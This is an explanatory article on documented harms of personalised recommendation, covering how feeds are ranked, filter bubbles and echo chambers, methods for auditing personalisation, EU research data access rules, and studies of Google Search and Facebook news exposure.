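# Documented harms of personalised recommendation: filter bubbles, unequal access to information, price steering and bias amplification

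## How personalised recommendation works and what it is accused of

A recommender is software that picks and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond to them. Recommenders choose the products Amazon suggests, the films on a Netflix home page, the next video on YouTube and the posts in a social network's feed. Search engines that adjust their results to the searcher are also recommenders, as are systems that choose an advertisement for each visitor to a web page. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Amazon built the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000. Social networks adopted recommenders later. Until 2016, Twitter mostly showed people posts written or shared by the accounts they followed. TikTok,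 which started that year, made algorithmic selection the core of its product.

Personalisation occurs when a system changes what it shows based on information about the user or the request, such as history, account, device, location or language. Two people can get different results for the same query without personalisation if the results changed for everyone between their searches. Researchers need controlled comparisons to rule this out.

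### From a click to a ranked list

Personalised recommendation starts with records of what a person opened, liked, bought, skipped or lingered over. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos for 20 seconds on average and skipping half of them, leaves records on more than half a million videos.

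No platform can score every item for every visitor while the visitor waits, so a fast, rough search first narrows the stock to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X (formerly Twitter) made this step unusually easy to examine on 13 August 2026, when it published the working code of its "For You" feed and the numbers it uses to rank posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes one component that collects fresh posts from the accounts a user follows and two others that search for promising posts from everyone else. A post that this stage misses cannot appear in the feed, even if it would have scored well later.

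A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, hide it, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author read the code with the help of AI, counts about sixty such predictions per post and 35 posts in the finished feed. The network bases its estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts, not on written rules about human psychology. Users count as similar mostly because they responded to the same posts, and posts mostly because the same users responded to them.

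The usual way to turn many predictions into one ranking is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ · P₁(u, i) + w₂ · P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · Pₙ(u, i)

P₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u will take action 1, such as a like, on item i. The company sets the weight w₁ for that action, and the items with the highest scores go to the top. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter was the first major social media platform to publish a formula of this form, in 2023. Facebook's 2018 score for "meaningful social interactions" had the same form, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. YouTube instead ranks by expected watch time. Before 2012 it ranked by clicks, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site until the company changed the rule.

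Companies predict clicks and replies rather than satisfaction or how well informed the public is, largely because they can measure clicks and replies immediately for every item. They also have a commercial reason, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, because session length, engagement and return visits represent the attention that platforms sell to advertisers.

In X's August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20, a click on "not interested" −43.2 and a report −234. These weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has received, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score at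 all. These figures also go out of date quickly. In the 2023 version, a reply weighed as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, and by December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

In a simple example of the rule, Ana and Ben open their feeds at the same moment, and the same three posts are available to both: a football clip, a report on a local election and a recipe. The example uses X's weights from August 2026 for only three actions, and the probabilities are invented.

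| User | Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Football clip | 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% | −0.026 | 3 |
| Ana | Election report | 4% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.098 | 1 |
| Ana | Recipe | 12% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.058 | 2 |
| Ben | Football clip | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.128 | 1 |
| Ben | Election report | 4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | −0.003 | 3 |
| Ben | Recipe | 8% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.028 | 2 |

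For Ana's election report the sum is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 − 43.2 × 0.0005, or about 0.098. Ana and Ben are equally likely to "like" the report, but she sees it first and he sees it last, mainly because she often replies to such posts. If the company counted only likes, Ben's order would stay the same, but Ana would see the recipe first, then the football post, then the election report, with no change in the data about her. Choosing the weights is therefore an editorial decision, even though nobody at the company has looked at the three posts.

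After calculating each post's score, X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and reorders the list so that neighbouring posts differ more. The system then logs how the user responds, but the responses are hard to interpret. If someone engages with the first, third and sixth of ten posts, that may reflect taste, or only the habit of paying more attention to the top of a page. Either way, the system uses the response in its next round of predictions, and researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

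Published code leaves much unexplained. Anyone can now read X's weights, but the probabilities come from a trained model. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that any political lean now sits in that model and no longer in lines of code that an outsider could point to. This is one reason most of the evidence on harm comes from observing what systems show rather than from studying how they work.

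### Why two people see different things

The largest source of difference is a person's own history. Ana's high reply probability comes from her past replies and from the behaviour of people with similar histories. Harms that depend on this history tend to build up with use, so a new account would show little of them.

Recommendations can also draw on group traits, which a company need not ask for. Platforms use age, gender, language and region when someone first joins, since they have little else to go on, and this information becomes less useful as they collect data on the person's behaviour. But that behaviour can carry the same information. Some years ago Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match film thumbnails to their race. Black users, for instance, saw a thumbnail with two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask for race or ethnicity.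 In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that the complaint and the reply are compatible, because viewing habits differ somewhat by race and a system that sorts people by those habits can come close to sorting them by race without anybody intending it. People of different races may therefore see different job advertisements even if the "race" field is deleted from a database.

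The third source is context, which includes the user's location, language, device and what they looked at a moment ago. A system can use it to personalise results even for someone with no history, such as a first-time visitor who searches for medical help in a minority language or opens an online shop on an expensive phone. Clearing cookies or logging out does not hide the language of a query.

### The charges

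The best-known accusation is that recommenders narrow the range of views and subjects a person sees by serving more of what they have already responded to. A related worry is that two people with the same need may not see the same important information or opportunities, such as a crisis helpline, health advice or a job advertisement, sometimes even though the advertiser wanted to reach both. Researchers use the term "delivery skew" for a gap between the audience an advertiser targeted and the people who saw the advert.

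Online shops are accused of price steering, which means showing some customers more expensive products first, and of price discrimination, which means charging some customers more for the same product. Critics also say that recommenders amplify biases in their data, for instance by showing popular items more often than people's tastes warrant, or by returning mostly pictures of men for a profession in which many women work.

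### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The first of these charges got its name from the American activist Eli Pariser, whose book *The Filter Bubble* appeared in May 2011. In an interview with The Marginalian that month (*The Filter Bubble*, 2011), Pariser traced the idea to a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalised for everyone. He and a friend tried a search and got almost entirely different results. The book opens with a similar story, which *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) quotes. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Pariser asked two friends, both educated, left-leaning white women from the American Northeast, to search for "BP". One got news of the spill. The other got investment information, and her first page of results had nothing about the spill except an advertisement from BP.

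Two searches by two people cannot show that personalisation caused the difference, let alone that it was common, but Pariser's larger argument did not depend on them. He told The Marginalian that our bubble fills with the things that most compel us to click, which are not the things we need to know. His favourite illustration was Facebook's "like" button. In Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble*, he observed that it is easy to like a friend's marathon but very hard to like the news that the war in Afghanistan is entering its tenth year. In terms of the scoring rule, he was objecting to the weights.

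The claim is hard to test because it combines several claims. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues identify four from the book: that personalisation indoctrinates us with our own ideas, leaves less room for chance discoveries, strengthens confirmation bias, and favours sex, power and gossip. Some of these could be true and others false. For example, a list of the day's most-clicked stories might be full of gossip even if every reader sees the same list.

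*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of the filter bubble that a study could check: "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time", as reproduced in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023). The decrease may occur in any dimension of diversity, but it must result from choices by those with a stake in the recommendations. A researcher therefore has to look at what the system recommends rather than what the person believes, specify which kind of diversity is at issue (topics, political slant, publishers), and measure it more than once. Two friends getting different results for "BP" would not meet this definition, because the difference doesn't show that either friend's results have narrowed. Since the term makes a distinct claim about technology,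 a study that blames the recommender must also show that the narrowing goes beyond what the person's own choices would have produced.

Many studies have used the term "filter bubble" for something else. Albert and colleagues analysed 40 of them and found that some looked for the bubble in the recommendations, some in what users then clicked or watched, and some in users' preferences. A system can offer a wide choice to someone who always picks the same thing, so a study that finds a bubble in what users click or watch does not contradict one that finds none in the recommendations.

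An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, whether or not an algorithm produced it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term for the internet in 2001. A mailing list of like-minded people can be an echo chamber without any recommender, and a person who watches videos alone can be in a filter bubble without belonging to any group. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 studies. They treat the filter bubble as something that happens to individuals and the echo chamber as a property of the wider system. Bruns instead defines both terms by whom people choose to connect or talk with, which leaves the algorithm out of the definition of a filter bubble. These differences in definition help explain why studies reach opposite results.

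### What personalisation is good for

Platforms need some way to order posts because users don't see them all. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their own feeds, so any order would have hidden most of them. Showing the newest posts first favours whoever posted last. A single list of the most popular items serves people with common tastes but fails those with rare ones, whereas recommenders can find the few people who care about an obscure subject and show it to them. However, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok, so the effects of recommenders, good or bad, are more reliable across large numbers of people than for any one person.

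Contact with like-minded people has its own value. Bruns mentions hobbyists who live far apart and members of vulnerable minorities who support one another, and doubts that such communities should be called filter bubbles. He also cites survey research in which people who came across news by accident on social media used more online news sources than people who did not use social media. This is only a correlation, since the two groups may differ in other ways, and it concerns social media as a whole rather than personalised ranking. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people without a feed would read more widely.

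Pariser told The Marginalian that the best arrangement for the near future was probably a mix of human editors and algorithms, which are very cheap once they are running. He thought editors take risks that a recommender avoids. For example, Netflix's recommender is more likely to suggest a film you will rate four out of five than one you are equally likely to rate five or one.

Whether a personalised ranking is better or worse than the alternative may also depend on the reader. Moehring, who studied news on the discussion site Reddit, notes that it is hard to predict whether ranking by engagement will promote better or worse material, because users' preferences and publishers' credibility vary widely. A personalised feed could be more reliable than a list of the most-clicked articles for someone who usually opens reliable sources, and less reliable for someone who usually opens unreliable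 ones.

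## How researchers tell personalisation from chance

Eli Pariser's friends may have got different results for "BP" for reasons other than personalisation. On a shopping site, results can change because a product sells out between one search and the next. Large sites run on several data centres, which sometimes return different results for the same search. Companies also run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compare the clicks or sales. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) had to separate these causes from personalisation when they tested 16 shopping and travel sites for *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*.

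### The twin control

Their solution was to run one of the accounts in each experiment twice. The second copy is the twin control. Suppose a team wants to know whether a shop personalises its search results for a regular customer:

1. The team creates two accounts with the same browser, settings and location, and no history. One is the control and the other is its twin.
2. The customer, the control and the twin send the same query at the same moment.
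3. The team compares the control with the twin and finds that 3% of their results differ. The accounts are identical, so this 3% is noise.
4. The team compares the customer with the control and finds that 14% of their results differ.
5. The team subtracts the noise and puts the remaining 11 percentage points down to personalisation.

The subtraction is an approximation. If noise and personalisation affect results independently, the share of results that personalisation changes is 1 − (1 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.03), or 11.3%. The error grows with the noise. If 30% of results differ between the twins and 40% differ between customer and control, subtraction gives 10 points and the formula gives about 14.

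The method gives only an overall rate. It can't show that personalisation put a particular product on the customer's page, because that product might belong to the 3%. A single query also provides far too little data, so Hannak and colleagues sent 20 different searches to each site and repeated them over several days.

The 11-point gap also doesn't show what the shop responded to, since the customer may differ from the control in purchase history, browser and location all at once. Researchers find out by changing one thing at a time. To test whether a site treats Safari users differently, they send one request from Safari and two from Firefox. If the Safari results differ from the Firefox results more than the two Firefox results differ from each other, the browser affects what the site shows.

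A/B tests complicate the comparison because a site can assign a visitor to a group at random and then store the group in a cookie. If both twins land in the same group by chance, the team underestimates the noise, so using several pairs is safer than using one. Hannak and colleagues counted some tests of this kind as personalisation, even though the versions were assigned at random.

### Two measures of difference

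The 14% figure alone doesn't show how the pages differ. Two pages can contain different items, or the same items in a different order, and researchers often measure these differences separately.

The Jaccard index measures overlap. It is the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for no shared items to 1 for the same set. Kendall's tau measures agreement in order. It takes every pair of items and checks whether both lists put the same one first. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in the opposite order and n items,

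τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A tau of 1 means identical order and −1 means exactly reversed order. Here are the first five results that a control account, Ana and Ben get for one query:

| Place | Control | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | A | B |
| 3 | C | C | C |
| 4 | D | E | D |
| 5 | E | D | F |

Ana has the same five items as the control, so their Jaccard index is 1. Five items make ten pairs. Ana's list reverses two of them, A with B and D with E, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Ben shares four items with the control out of six that appear on either list, so their Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. Those four are in the same order, so their tau is 1. A study needs both measures to detect both Ana's reordered items and Ben's replaced item.

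Both numbers also need a twin control, because an index of 0.67 is unremarkable if identical accounts average 0.7. Tau weights a swap of the last two items the same as a swap of the first two, though shoppers are more likely to buy items near the top. Neither measure shows whether item F is more expensive or more partisan than item E, so a study of harm also has to measure price, political slant or whatever else is at issue.

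### Fake accounts and real people's records

Researchers can measure exposure (what the system displays), behaviour (what people click, watch or buy) or belief. Audits with sock puppets, which are automated or fake accounts that pose as users, measure exposure. Because the researcher controls each account's entire history, they can trace differences in results to differences in history. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one sock puppet on Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 American election and one on TikTok's For You feed before the 2025 German election. Both accounts interacted mainly with political posts. They collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours of swiping. The software saved each post as it arrived, so posts that their authors later deleted stayed in the data.

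Sock puppets are limited because they choose videos by a fixed rule rather than by taste, and few people watch that way. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that it is hard for an audit to represent rare, heavy consumers of extreme material without assuming they watch far more of it than any real person does. Their more basic objection is that an ordinary audit does not show what a viewer would have watched without recommendations. Suppose a bot that always clicks the top recommendation ends up with 30% partisan videos. If the same viewer would have chosen 40% without recommendations, the recommender has made the viewing less partisan, even though the 30% figure alone might suggest bias.

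Records from real people solve the problem of realism. Users can donate the data a platform holds on them, or join a panel whose software logs their browsing for months. Hannak and colleagues recruited more than 300 people online and used the participants' accounts and cookies alongside the twin-control method. Donated data and browsing logs mostly measure behaviour. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that panel studies record what people clicked on YouTube but not what it recommended, so the recommender could be promoting material that users ignore. Donated data can show what users were exposed to if the file lists what the platform displayed. But donation is still largely retrospective, as Boutopoulou (2026) writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, and some posts may have disappeared by the time a researcher looks for them. Volunteers may also differ from people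 who don't take part.

Asking people about their feeds is cheaper, but the answers measure perception. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026) reports a survey of 451 Romanian Facebook users conducted in March and April 2025. Respondents rated statements such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs". Agreement could reflect a narrow feed, a person's choice of friends or a belief about how Facebook works. The sample was also self-selected, and fewer than 7% of the 6,625 people who opened the survey finished it. The paper suggests that algorithms "may create an illusion of diversity" while amplifying partisan exposure, but a one-off survey with no record of anyone's feed cannot test that.

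### Bots that replay real histories

Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed "counterfactual bots" to supply the comparison that audits and panels lack. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users. In the first phase of each experiment, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about all four. In the second phase, one bot watched the next 60 videos in that person's history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One of these three always took the top recommendation beside the current video, another picked at random from the first 30 recommendations there, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the home page.

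After scoring every video for partisanship, they subtracted:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have served to someone with the same viewing history. The average result was positive, most strongly for heavy viewers of partisan videos. YouTube's recommendations are partly random, so the experiment can give different results for the same history. The team therefore repeated it 2.6 times per history on average.

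The design also lets researchers deliberately oversample rare types of viewer. Histories dominated by far-right channels made up 1.12% of the sample but 93 of the 125 histories in this experiment.

The bots measure exposure under different rules for choosing videos, not belief. The real person's viewing history is an imperfect measure of preference, because YouTube was already recommending videos and the person may have clicked some of them. The comparison is therefore between someone who chooses what to watch on YouTube and someone who only follows its recommendations. It does not show what the person would have watched if YouTube had no recommender. The partisanship scores are also coarse, because every video from a channel gets the same score.

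### Field experiments and simulations

In a randomised field experiment, researchers randomly assign real users to different versions of a feed and compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference beyond chance must come from the feed. Researchers can measure what people see and do by logging it, and what they think by surveying them before and after. This is the most direct way to find out whether a recommender changes people's opinions.

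A platform can change the ranking for thousands of users and record everything they do. It also decides whether to run the experiment and which data to share with outsiders. Researchers without its help can ask volunteers to switch a feed setting or install a browser extension that reorders or hides posts after they arrive. An extension works only on posts the platform has already chosen to send, and it usually doesn't affect the phone app. Sometimes an outside event divides users into groups without researchers being involved, and Pappalardo and colleagues class studies of such events as controlled too.

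Even randomised experiments can mismeasure an effect when participants influence one another. Suppose half the users of a network get a feed with less political content and so share less of it. Their friends in the other half then see less political content too, so the measured difference between the halves is smaller than the real effect of changing everybody's feed. This breaks what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that one person's outcome not depend on which group someone else is in. Experiments also tend to be short and to restrict who can take part, so their results may not hold for other people or over years of use.

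Simulations avoid these practical limits by replacing the users, and often the platform, with a model. A researcher can run a feedback loop for a thousand rounds, change one parameter and run it again. Anyone with the code can reproduce the result. But a simulation doesn't measure real people's exposure, behaviour or beliefs. It shows what would follow if its assumptions about how people choose were true. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that those assumptions are strong and that simulations rarely reveal unexpected effects. If a modeller assumes that users click only on what they agree with, the model will easily produce a filter bubble. Simulations are more useful for showing that a mechanism could work, or for planning an experiment, than for estimating how large a harm is.

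### Access to platform data

Companies routinely run randomised experiments on their own recommenders, but outsiders seldom see the results. Outside researchers have also lost much of their access to platform data. They used to collect posts in bulk through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. X ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024. X's enterprise access costs about $42,000 a month, according to *Regulating pressing systemic risks*.

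Some platforms' terms of service prohibit scraping, the automated copying of public pages. Using sock puppets, or fake accounts, can also conflict with the terms. Bekavac and Mayer added an appendix to their study to discuss the clauses relevant to their fake accounts and justify the method.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives researchers a legal claim to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers public data and has applied since 2023. Most platforms meet it by offering a research API that requires an application and a contract. Bekavac and Mayer tested Meta's and TikTok's APIs by looking up the posts their sock puppets had seen, and up to about half the posts were missing. For one Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 pieces of data, of which Meta's research API offered 100 and its web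 page for researchers offered 14. Request limits were as low as about 1,000 a week. The test used two accounts that watched election content, so it can't represent everything on Instagram and TikTok, and both companies have since revised what they count as public. However, the posts were not missing at random, so a study that relies on these interfaces may get biased as well as incomplete data. The European Commission has preliminarily found both companies in breach of Article 40(12).

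The Commission went further against X, fining it €120 million on 5 December 2025, partly because its terms prohibited researchers from scraping public information. This was the Commission's first penalty under the Digital Services Act, as Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the December decision. The American government applied in September to support the challenge, Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

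Public posts are of limited use for studying personalisation, because even a complete archive of TikTok would not show which videos each user was shown. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could include such records, and researchers have asked for the results of the platforms' own A/B tests. The detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, study a "systemic risk" in the EU, meet strict data-protection standards and apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the platform's home country then decides on the application. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

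The European Commission wrote in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Four months later, regulators had still not approved any applications, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk on the state of the scheme that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave in Hamburg.

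Applicants have to show that the data they want are necessary and proportionate, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that they may not know enough about what a company holds to specify what they need. The act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data for this reason, but according to Bruns these remain "underdeveloped and highly superficial". The number of services the law covers is growing. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

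## How far search engines and news feeds narrow what people see

Researchers who have recorded what search engines and feeds display have mostly found less narrowing than Eli Pariser expected. Google showed Democrats and Republicans largely the same news sites. Facebook's ranking removed a small share of opposing news from feeds that were already one-sided because of who people's friends were. But the best studies of both cover 2020 or earlier, and a more recent audit of X found a clear political tilt.

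### How much of a search page is personal

The team that tested shopping sites with twin controls had already audited search engines in 2013. In an extended version of that audit, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run a fixed list of searches. After allowing for noise, they attributed 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's to personalisation, or between one and two results on a page of ten. Personalisation was more common towards the bottom of the page, and most common for queries about politics, news and local businesses. They found no noticeable personalisation on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that says it does not personalise, which suggests that their method was not mistaking noise for personalisation.

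To find the cause, the team created accounts that each differed in one respect, such as profile details, browser, past searches, past clicks or browsing history, and ran 120 queries from them. Only being logged in and the location of the computer's internet address measurably changed the results on either search engine. Pariser's mechanism depends on the search engine responding to a person's past clicks, which apparently didn't happen here. But the test accounts presumably had much shorter histories than the volunteers' own, so the experiment can't rule out effects that take years to build up.

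Google's results did depend on what a person had searched for a moment earlier. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results for the second search included the chain's shops in Hawaii.

Hannák and colleagues warned that their figures might hold only for a short time, because search engines keep changing. A later audit led by Ronald Robertson found even less personalisation. His team compared entire Google result pages in a logged-in window and a private one, and found negligible or non-significant differences, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits. Both windows share a location, so this comparison would miss results that vary by place. The review also notes that the finding may apply only to social and political queries.

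### The same few outlets for everyone

*Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (Haim, Graefe and Brosius, 2018) reports two studies of personalisation in the German version of Google News. One varied the preferences that users state openly, and the other varied the browsing behaviour from which Google might infer their interests. Browsing behaviour had a small effect on the diversity of content, and the studies found no other effect of personalisation, although news aggregators might be expected to personalise more than search engines because they choose stories before anyone types a query. The paper also found that Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that many Germans read.

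*Auditing News Curation Systems* (2019) describes an American study in which Nechushtai and Lewis found that Google News recommended very similar stories to users with different politics and locations. However, five outlets supplied 49% of the 1,653 recommendations.

Search results can be concentrated among a few outlets even when a single page looks varied. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) examined Google's news tab in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. For 40% of queries, no outlet appeared twice in the results, but the same outlets kept appearing across different queries. Results on some individual topics were also concentrated. For example, five outlets supplied all 50 results collected from five searches about an Uber drivers' strike in Brazil. Outlets that published more articles on a topic were more likely to appear, which favours large newsrooms.

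When Google shows everyone the same publishers, it narrows what people see, but it does not create a filter bubble in Pariser's sense, which would differ from person to person. It even works against separate bubbles, because people who disagree about politics see the same sources. Turning off personalisation would not help a local newspaper that Google rarely lists.

### What Google showed and what people chose

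Audits with test accounts don't show what real partisans see when they type their own queries. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, which *Nature* published in 2023. They used a browser extension to save the result pages volunteers saw, collecting 105,327 pages from 276 Americans around the 2018 election and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. They also recorded which results people followed and which sites they visited, whether through Google or not.

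Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The researchers compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

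The 2020 gap in what Google showed people is about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in what people visited is closer to that between Fox News and Breitbart.

Even the small gap in Google's results may come from people with different politics searching for different things, rather than from personalisation. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly different news from independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the wording of their queries.

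Unreliable news sites appeared on about 2% of search result pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020. About 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to such sites.

Robertson and colleagues had no unpersonalised copy of each page for comparison, so they measured whether partisans saw different sources but could not measure how much Google personalised the results. They also scored whole websites, so the scores would not have changed if Google had shown Democrats and Republicans different articles from the same newspaper.

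Search may bring people of different politics to the same sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared people who reached news sites through Google with those who came another way. The researchers placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and calculated the variance in political position within each site's audience. The variance averaged 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. This is a correlation, and people may search for different subjects from those they read about on a favourite site, but the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if search sorted readers by party.

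### Facebook friends, ranking and clicks

People on a social network choose their sources before the site ranks anything, so a study has to separate the effects of their choices from those of ranking. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who all worked for Facebook, had the internal data to do this in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. Over six months from July 2014, they followed 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, and looked at 226,000 links to "hard" news such as politics and world affairs. They called a story cross-cutting for a user if people on the other political side were more likely to share it.

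If liberals had received stories from random users, about 45% would have been cross-cutting, meaning aligned with conservative views. Among the stories their friends shared, only 24% were. Ranking then made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than one that matched their views, and conservatives 5% less likely. After adjusting for position in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story they saw, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

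If a share x of the available stories is cross-cutting and a step multiplies their relative chance of getting through by r, the new share is

x′ = rx / (rx + 1 − x)

For liberals, ranking lowers the share from 24% to 0.92 × 0.24 / (0.92 × 0.24 + 0.76), or about 22.5%. Applying the rule to each step gives the last two rows of the table below.

| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
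|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Left after ranking | about 22.5% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing content more than algorithms did. That holds for conservatives. Among liberals, however, friends accounted for most of the narrowing, and algorithmic ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking, based on the published ratios.

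The conclusion drew criticism the day it appeared. In *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (Social Media Collective, 2015), Christian Sandvig pointed out that only 9% of Facebook users stated their politics, and that the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those statements. The study therefore covered about 4% of users, and people who state their politics may well read news differently from those who don't. In *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?* (2015), Hargittai objected that the *Science* article gave this limitation too little prominence.

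Sandvig also rejected the comparison between the effects of ranking and of users' choices. Users choose from what the ranking has left them, so the two effects occur in sequence, and he likened the study to asking whether smoking or coal dust is worse for miners who smoke. Gateway Journalism Review (2015) summarised a related point by Zeynep Tufekci and Nathan Jurgenson that the effects add up, so the algorithm narrows the news beyond what people's own habits would do. This criticism does not dispute the measured percentages, but it undermines any claim that they clear the algorithm of blame.

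Another problem is that Facebook suggests people to befriend, so some of the narrowing that the study attributed to friendship may have started with a recommender. Messing later accepted in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the original comparison had ignored this possibility. Nobody outside Facebook could estimate the size of this effect from the published data.

### Political news on Facebook in 2020

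In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), González-Bailón and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news that people could have seen, because a friend, page or group had posted it, with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with. They reported that ideological segregation was high and rose at each step. They also found a substantial part of the news ecosystem that only conservatives consumed, with no equivalent among liberals. David Lazer, one of the lead researchers, told Northeastern Global News that pages and groups, rather than posts by individual users, drove much of the segregation.

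Messing disputed the claim about ranking, and the argument depends on how the segregation index works. Suppose cⱼ conservatives and lⱼ liberals see item j, and that conservatives and liberals make C and L views in total. Then

S = Σ (cⱼ/C) · cⱼ/(cⱼ + lⱼ) − Σ (lⱼ/L) · cⱼ/(cⱼ + lⱼ)

The first sum is the conservative share of the audience for the items an average conservative sees, and the second is the same share for the items an average liberal sees. The index is 0 if both sides see the same items in the same proportions and 1 if they see none of the same items.

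S depends on whether an "item" means a website or a single web page. Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives each see one story from a newspaper that only their side reads, and one YouTube clip that only their side watches. Counted by page, the two sides share nothing, so S is 1. Counted by website, S is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, because both sides use YouTube. If ranking then removes the clips, S rises to 1 by website and stays at 1 by page, although neither side has lost any opposing material.

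In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), an exchange of letters in *Science*, Messing noted that segregation on Facebook rose after ranking when researchers counted by website, but showed no meaningful change overall when they counted by page. He also cited an experiment in which users with the ranked feed saw less political content from like-minded sources than users who saw the newest posts first.

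González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure combines opposite effects. When they counted by page, ranking increased segregation in news that users and pages posted, but greatly reduced it in news from groups. Ranking also increased segregation for people with a strong interest in politics. Their measure of how far audiences cluster at the two political extremes rose after ranking, whether they counted pages or websites. They added that the chronological experiment covered about 23,000 people and addressed a different question.

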